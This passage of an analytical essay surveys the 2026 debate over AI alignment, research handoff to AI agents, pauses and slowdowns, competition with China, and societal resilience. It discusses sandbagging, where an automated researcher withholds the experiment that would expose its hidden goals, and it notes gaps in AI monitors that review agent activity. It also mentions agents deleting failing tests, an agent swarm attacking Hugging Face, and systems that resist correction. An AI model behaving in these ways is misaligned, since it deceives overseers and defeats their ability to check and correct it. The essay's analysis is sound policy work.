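Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one AI model share far more. A company could reduce this overlap by using models from several developers, though those models also learn from much of the same text.

Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks much of alignment research resembles ordinary science, in which people can test a hypothesis or repeat an experiment. He would automate that part first and use it to improve the tools for judging the rest. For instance, AI agents could run thousands of experiments on how well people supervise work they don't fully understand. He admits that these tools may have limits, and doubts, for example, that they would let typical online gig workers evaluate new research in string theory.

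This is a sensible order of work, but it doesn't remove the difficulty that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Someone eventually has to decide whether a supervision method that worked on weaker systems will work on a stronger one. They propose either training agents on research that people can check and learning to predict when the skill carries over, or breaking hard judgements into parts that people can check. Neither approach is ready, and the second still requires someone to combine the parts, whose errors may be linked.

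They do not think the problem is hopeless. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky in August 2026. The transcript (gustaf, 2026, in *Transcript*) records strong disagreement when Yudkowsky suggested that present human institutions could not align a superintelligence.

### Handing over the checking and the decisions

An automated researcher with its own goals could do harm without making a visible mistake. Suppose a company asks for the ten most useful experiments on hidden goals, and the system leaves out the one that would expose it. Reviewers would still see ten reasonable proposals. Carlsmith calls deliberately withholding good work "sandbagging". He thinks people might still get useful research from such a system, but finds the prospect "quite scary", because they could not trust the researcher and would have to judge every result on its merits.

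How much damage this could do depends on what people still check. Pistillo and colleagues define "handoff" as AI companies delegating their research to AI agents until no human takes part. They divide the research into doing the work, reviewing it, and deciding what to do next. Handoff of the first is nearly complete at Anthropic, where agents wrote more than 90% of the code added by November 2026.

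AI monitors now do most of the review of agent activity at Anthropic. They flag roughly 100,000 records a week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of those. Since the monitors flag one or two records in a thousand, people read at most about one in a million of all records. This is less careless than it sounds, because most records are routine and the 50 are not a random sample. But people will rarely see anything the monitors miss, and a monitor built on a model similar to the agent's may miss exactly what the agent got wrong.

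People still make most of the decisions and help with much of the longer work. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours at OpenAI needed a person to step in at least once.

Competition discourages companies from keeping people involved. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without that wait, a session would finish in about a fifth of the time, so a company that waits could fall behind competitors that don't. The companies expect to complete the handoff in 2027 or 2028.

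Carlsmith thinks automated research need not exclude people in this way. People could evaluate results as the agents produced them and intervene only when they saw a problem. This would preserve most of the speed, provided that people could recognise the problems. A company would also have to spend far more human time on review than Anthropic appears to spend on its 50 records a week.

### OpenAI's readiness to hold back

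Pachocki calls alignment "the core problem in AI research". He distinguishes getting a system to pursue its assigned goal from getting it to hold good values that still guide it in unfamiliar or confusing situations. He considers the second more important in the long term, and wants future systems to keep those values whether or not they believe anyone is watching.

In the same essay, published on 6 September 2026, he wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". He believed no AI company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until governments or other bodies could enforce shared safety standards.

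Yet OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, which Pachocki sees as the only way to stay at the frontier. It has prioritised this and automated alignment research over improving its models' mathematics. He wants the automated researchers to work on alignment as they improve, but concedes that progress on alignment may not outpace progress in general intelligence by enough. OpenAI is therefore trying to solve alignment faster while shortening the time it has to do so.

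The promise to hold back "as needed" is hard to assess because it sets no threshold. OpenAI's decision three weeks later not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows that it will accept some commercial cost. But a company can cancel a release and still train larger models or use the unreleased one for its own research. Outsiders could judge the promise better if OpenAI planted harmful plans in its agents' work, published the share its monitors caught, and said in advance how low that share could fall before it stopped scaling.

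## Should alignment come first, ahead of slowing down or building resilience?

A government that takes existential risk from AI seriously can fund alignment research, slow the development of more powerful systems, or make society more resilient. Most people in the debate want some of each, but they disagree about which should get priority for new funding and laws.

### Scale, neglect and tractability

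People usually argue for prioritising a problem by showing that it is large, that few others are working on it, and that more work would help. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, makes this case for prioritising the dangers of advanced AI. The dangers it lists include bioweapons and small groups seizing power as well as misaligned systems, so only part of the case is about alignment.

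We can measure the scale of the risk by its expected value, which is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance that eight billion people die amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Cutting that chance to 9% would save 80 million lives in expectation. Even if this cost $100 billion, it would be only $1,250 per life, without counting anyone who might be born later.

The inputs are subjective judgements, though, as Christiano says of his own figures. A programme that cut the risk by a tenth would save 80 million expected lives if the risk is 10%, but about 3 million if it is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimated. Christiano's 2023 figures also implied that most people would die in only about half of takeovers, so a 10% risk of takeover means a smaller risk that everyone dies. But 3 million lives is still a great many, so there is a case for doing something even on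 a very low estimate.

The calculation is easy to abuse when the probabilities are tiny. By the same arithmetic, a funding proposal with a one-in-100-million chance of preventing extinction would save 80 lives on average. Nobody could tell that chance from one in 100 billion, which would make the proposal almost worthless, so money would tend to go to whoever described the biggest disaster. It is more reasonable to act on a risk of several percent, since people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely.

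One researcher's share of the benefit will still look tiny. If 5,000 people together cut the risk by one percentage point, each lowers it by two in a million on average. That doesn't make the work a bad bet, because we can judge the combined effort instead.

A more serious problem is that extra work might not lower the risk. If a programme has a 60% chance of lowering it by one percentage point and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, perhaps by helping companies deploy dangerous systems sooner, the expected number of lives saved falls from 80 million to 16 million. If the probabilities are reversed, the programme causes 16 million deaths in expectation. Larger stakes therefore increase the harm from a counterproductive programme as well as the benefit from a good one.

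A treaty or better computer security would be worth as much as alignment work if it lowered the risk by the same amount. The choice between them depends on how much each can achieve for a given amount of money and effort, and therefore partly on how much people are already doing on each.

### How little goes into safety now

80,000 Hours cites a 2025 count of 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI, about 600 of them in technical research. The count covered only organisations that describe their work as AI safety, and 80,000 Hours thinks the true number is a few thousand. By comparison, the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, has 3,000–4,000 employees, and the World Health Organization has more than 8,000.

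The field's small size matters because the first people to work on a problem usually achieve the most. If each doubling of staff brings the same amount of progress, going from 1,000 researchers to 2,000 achieves as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000, with a hundredth as many new researchers. The field had about 400 people in 2022 and has grown by roughly 40% a year since. That is faster than most fields grow, but much slower than the leading AI companies' combined revenue, which more than tripled in 2024 alone.

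Once AI agents do much of the research, staff numbers matter less because computing power becomes the limit. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how AI developers divide their computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The figure covers one week at one company, which decided for itself what to count as safety, but it leaves a lot of room for an increase.

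In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. In the model, shifting computing power from customers to safety research early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower.

These two results are closer than they look. A model of this kind adds up the danger over time into a total hazard H, and the chance of catastrophe is

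P = 1 − e^(−H)

The extra safety research lowers a 75% chance to 51%, which reduces the hazard from 1.39 to 0.71. It lowers a 25% chance to 14%, which reduces the hazard from 0.29 to 0.15. The hazard falls by about half in both cases, but the size of that reduction depends on Gan's assumption about how well safety research works, which nobody has measured. In the model, moving computing power to safety research could be very worthwhile if the research succeeds, and customers could absorb the loss without any delay to new abilities.

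### The case for stopping first

MIRI expects alignment research to take far longer than companies will allow, so it wants a halt first. The AI Futures Project now recommends something similar. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the group argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower progress, even with AI systems helping with the safety research. It wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal.

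Christiano calls for a narrower pause, covering only work on training algorithms and lasting until companies have fixed their security. He told Patel that waiting until the middle of an intelligence explosion to slow down would have serious drawbacks, partly because of the risk of theft. Constantin reports that Christiano estimates the security fixes would take at least months, and possibly six to twelve. Intruders recently got into OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems and reached Slack or OpenAI's shared code, with enough access to extract most of the work on algorithms.

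On this argument, security comes before alignment, because a company that can't keep its methods secret can't gain much time by slowing down. The argument is persuasive even for someone who thinks a takeover is unlikely, since theft would also arm criminals and hostile governments. It doesn't show that all research has to stop in the meantime, because a company could keep testing its existing models, which alignment researchers need most.

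One objection to any pause is that researchers would have nothing useful to do with the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says this was true in 2023, when models could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. GPT-4's lie to the TaskRabbit worker suggests that he understates what there was to study then, but he is right that there is much more to study in current models. He now thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

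Researchers might still reach a point where they need stronger models to make progress. According to a reply to *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, people could then end the pause and proceed slowly, and hardly anyone has yet tried to make progress on alignment by theory alone. The reply adds that a slowdown has the same difficulty as a pause, because people who keep building stronger systems also need some way to know that the next one is safe. Ending the pause and proceeding slowly is a good answer if governments can control how the pause ends, but if every company rushes to catch up, the world could lose much of the time it gained.

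An incomplete pause makes such a rush more likely. *We’re not ready*, an earlier contribution to the debate, warns that calling for a pause might lead to a temporary ban on large training runs that leaves algorithms and hardware free to improve. If algorithms kept doubling the efficiency of training every four and a half months, the first large run after an 18-month ban would get 16 times as much out of the same chips. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly without large runs to test them on, but the jump could still be large. Christiano's proposal has the advantage of covering algorithms as well.

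### Slowing down without stopping

Dario Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He wants legislation that includes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and some control over the overall pace of the frontier.

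The speed limit is the most specific. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60–90 days before using it to improve future models. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version. Other researchers have used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much time such waits would gain. The figures for superintelligence come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the others from Lifland:

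| Measure | What it would delay | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90 day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
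| Six-week delay to a pretraining run | Dangerous abilities | 2–3 days |

The delays are short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If research speed doubled with every six months of progress in the models a company used, a company using a model two months out of date would still work at about 79% of full speed, so a year's research would take about 15 months.

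Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but 126 days is about a third of a year. The estimates all come from one uncertain forecasting model, but the real gain would have to be about three times as large to reach even one year. The waits would also have to apply widely. Lifland's figures for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

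The mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about the 14-day promise. He had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) revises the slower speed to 85 km/h. Häggström optimistically assumes that Anthropic would go through six more generations of models, so the 14-day waits would total 12 weeks. Lifland is less critical, calling the promise "non-negligible" and useful practice for a longer wait.

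The AI Futures Project prefers to limit how much computing power companies can use to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its computing work and that auditors check what it was for. In one illustration, capability research drops from 66% of computing power to 20%, and 51% goes to customers. Dean and Larsen admit that companies could cheat their basic scheme, but think extra checks could keep the error to about 6%. Such a limit would slow research throughout the year, whereas a waiting period affects only the use of the newest model.

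In Gan's model, cutting capability research as well as taking computing power from customers does at most one point better than taking it from customers alone. But the regulator in the model has to keep every delay within a set limit, so we can't use this result to judge whether a slowdown lasting many years would do better.

Amodei's critics also doubt that a company can both lead a race and restrain it. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which good safety practices attract the best recruits and other companies copy those practices. He concedes that a company has more influence when it is ahead, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this means running two races, one to superintelligence and one to a safety standard he considers far too low.

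The Future of Life Institute is harsher, and wants Anthropic to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement and to press for a law that makes its competitors stop too. In November 2026 two of the institute's founders signed a statement condemning Anthropic's pursuit, along with the psychologist Steven Pinker and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf. The institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) accuses the company of warning the public about a technology that it presents to investors as a competitive advantage.

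The critics are right that Anthropic's research adds to the pressure on its rivals. It is much harder to say whether the industry would be safer without Anthropic, because others would probably have built similar systems, perhaps with less outside scrutiny. The dispute shows why voluntary restraint is fragile. Industry insiders interviewed for *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) said it may be impossible to reconcile the race with safety.

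### Whether China would stop too

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would not slow down too. An American pause might then just hand the lead to a government that cares less about safety and could use AI to dominate others.

The strength of this objection depends on how dangerous the technology is. Let q be the chance that the first superintelligence escapes human control, whoever builds it. The winner of the race gains an advantage only in the remaining 1 − q of cases. If q is 90%, as MIRI believes, winning is worth a tenth of what it would be with a controllable system, so there is little reason to race. If q is 10%, winning keeps most of its value. The calculation also changes if one side would be more careful. Someone who puts q at 20% for an American company and 40% for a Chinese one can want America to win for the sake of safety, provided that racing doesn't raise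 the American company's risk to 40%.

Amodei has a partial answer that doesn't rely on China's cooperation. According to Mowshowitz, he argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Amodei supports export controls, for example, and wants talks with China about safety. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

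Lifland accepts that America has a lead but thinks it is much shorter than the years alignment will need. Lifland therefore thinks a deal is probably necessary, and that if China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States should resume development as slowly as it could without losing. This is a better plan than an unconditional pause because it covers what to do if talks fail. But it would be hard to judge when they had failed, because American companies would have billions of dollars at stake in the decision and officials would have poor information about what Chinese laboratories were doing.

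Christiano's worry about theft also weakens the objection. If China can copy America's best system, racing ahead doesn't produce much of a lead. Better security would make a pause safer and protect a lead, so both sides should want it.

Alignment research has an advantage here because a country can pursue it without anyone else's agreement. It can double its spending whatever China does, and can publish methods that make Chinese systems safer too. This is a good reason to start with alignment, but it isn't evidence that alignment research alone would be enough.

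### Making society harder to damage

Kapoor and colleagues want a broad range of defences, with alignment as only one of them. They call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they argue that people can't rely on every developer to align its models or on governments to keep those models from people who would misuse them.

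Even perfect alignment at a careful company doesn't make a careless company's system safer unless the careless company adopts the same methods. A hospital that can keep working when its computers fail has some protection from either company's system. It also has some protection from hackers and ordinary software faults, so money spent on this resilience isn't wasted if fears of misaligned AI turn out to be exaggerated.

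Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming part of the core functioning of America's critical infrastructure faster than operators are learning to guard against the risks. An electricity company that can no longer run its network without AI can't switch the AI off when it misbehaves. Keeping manual controls, and staff who know how to use them, would preserve the option of switching it off.

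Resilience would help most against systems that are dangerous but not overwhelming. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a persistent network of hijacked computers. He thinks this could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Better-protected computers would make such a swarm less likely to succeed, and backups would help people recover.

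The same measures might achieve very little against a superintelligence. Manual controls don't help much if the system can deceive or threaten the staff who operate them. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that one system could overcome society's defences so easily, partly because they think technology changes institutions slowly. People who expect an intelligence explosion can still support resilience, since it might stop the weaker systems that come first, but they can't reasonably treat it as a replacement for alignment.

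Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing down can buy valuable time to shape the effects of technology, but they object to protecting existing arrangements for their own sake. Their example is people who resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. Resilience also needs capable AI in the right places, such as programs that find and repair weaknesses in old software. A pause that denied defenders better tools could therefore do some harm, although attackers would have to wait too.

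### Whether alignment is the wrong goal

A more fundamental criticism is that no amount of alignment research could achieve what its supporters hope for. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026), Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence argues that alignment is not well defined, that nobody can guarantee it, and that it would not be enough to keep society safe. Großmann objects in particular to MIRI's idea of halting development until alignment is solved, because it treats alignment as a problem that one solution could settle permanently.

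The first claim starts from the fact that people's values conflict and change. AI systems might change the values we use to judge them, for instance by making people more comfortable with machines that act independently. Judging a system by its eventual effects doesn't solve the problem. If an AI had invented the Transformer in 2000 and the invention later did great harm, we could call it misaligned only in hindsight.

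This is a strong argument against promising an AI that serves "human values" in general, but a much weaker one against the kind of alignment that matters most for existential risk. People who disagree about religion, taxes or free speech can still agree that an AI system should not disable its off switch or break into another company's computers. Großmann accepts that developers can specify narrow targets, such as keeping an agent to a list of approved actions.

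Großmann's second claim draws on results from computer science. No general procedure can decide, for every sufficiently expressive system, whether an action will cause harm, and even simple properties of some neural networks can take impractically long to check in the worst case. But these proofs concern all possible systems, so they don't rule out checking the particular one a developer is building. Programmers often prove that a particular program will eventually stop, for example, even though no program can decide this for every other program. Developers could also choose designs that are easier to check, though today's large networks are not among them.

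People will probably still have to accept some uncertainty about their most powerful systems. Großmann argues that even near-perfect alignment may not be good enough, because rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times. Most such failures would stay small, but the attack on Hugging Face grew after one agent found a way in and hundreds of others joined it. Developers therefore have to limit how far a failure can spread as well as how often it happens.

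The third claim is the strongest. Großmann cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which groups of AI agents achieved business goals better than single agents but followed ethical principles less well, even though the underlying models had the same training. None of the experiments Großmann cites started with agents shown to be perfectly aligned, so they don't prove that perfectly aligned agents would behave badly in groups. But developers won't have perfectly aligned agents either, and they can't assume that testing one agent predicts how thousands will behave together.

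Harm can also come from help that looks innocent. A small group of hackers might give up on a target because they don't know the software it runs on. An AI system could make the attack possible by explaining the software, interpreting some logs and adapting some code, which are all reasonable requests by themselves. Similarly, the work of sending hundreds of applications used to protect public offices from being flooded with them. AI removes that protection even if every system does exactly what its user asks.

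Aligned systems can also do serious harm, because some developers and users will want them to. 80,000 Hours warns that a small group with a vast AI workforce would depend far less on other people and might be able to seize power. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse to obey. Perfectly obedient AI systems would remove that check, so better alignment could make this danger worse.

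Training a system to have good values of its own, as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wants, might restore a check on coups, because the system could refuse to help with one. But a system that can refuse its owner's orders can also refuse correction. Developers would need to teach it to decline to do harm without resisting correction, and laws would have to prevent any small group from secretly changing its training. Technical research can help with the training, but passing those laws is a political task.

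These objections show that alignment alone wouldn't make AI safe, not that it is unimportant. Even a society with excellent laws and strong institutions could lose control of a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Großmann agrees that alignment research is useful, and recommends investing in resilience now without waiting for a solution that may never come. That is sensible as long as the money isn't taken from the small amount that alignment already gets.

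### How the priorities help and hinder one another

Alignment research and slower progress depend on each other. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that people must have enough time at each stage of development to make sure that the next systems won't destroy humanity. Automated alignment research can shorten that time but not eliminate it. A pause achieves little unless people use it to work on safety. If progress on alignment depends on computing power multiplied by time, a company that gives safety 12% of its research computing power makes twice as much progress in each extra month as it would at 6%.

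Alignment research can also make it politically easier to slow down. Governments are more likely to restrain companies if they see evidence that a particular model hides its mistakes or misbehaves when it detects no monitoring. The evaluators Amodei wants inside companies could provide such evidence. Resilience makes early failures survivable, which gives people a chance to learn from them.

The main conflict between prioritising alignment and slowing down is that some alignment work speeds up deployment. Training with human feedback turned language models into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use. Customers dislike an agent that deletes failing tests, so a company that fixes this behaviour can sell the agent more widely and trust it with more of the company's research. If the fix removes only the visible faults, the company may be moving faster with a system that is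 no safer. Similarly, in Gan's model, a company normally loses little by committing computing power to safety before it knows which methods will work, but it can lose more if the safety work also makes AI more capable.

Not all alignment research has this effect. Companies already have a strong commercial reason to fix faults that customers notice. They have much less reason to pay for tests that could show a profitable model to be unsafe, or for research into whether a system would still behave well once it had the power to resist. A government or charity with money for alignment will therefore usually achieve more by funding the second kind of work, particularly if it, or someone it can persuade, has the authority to delay a system that fails.
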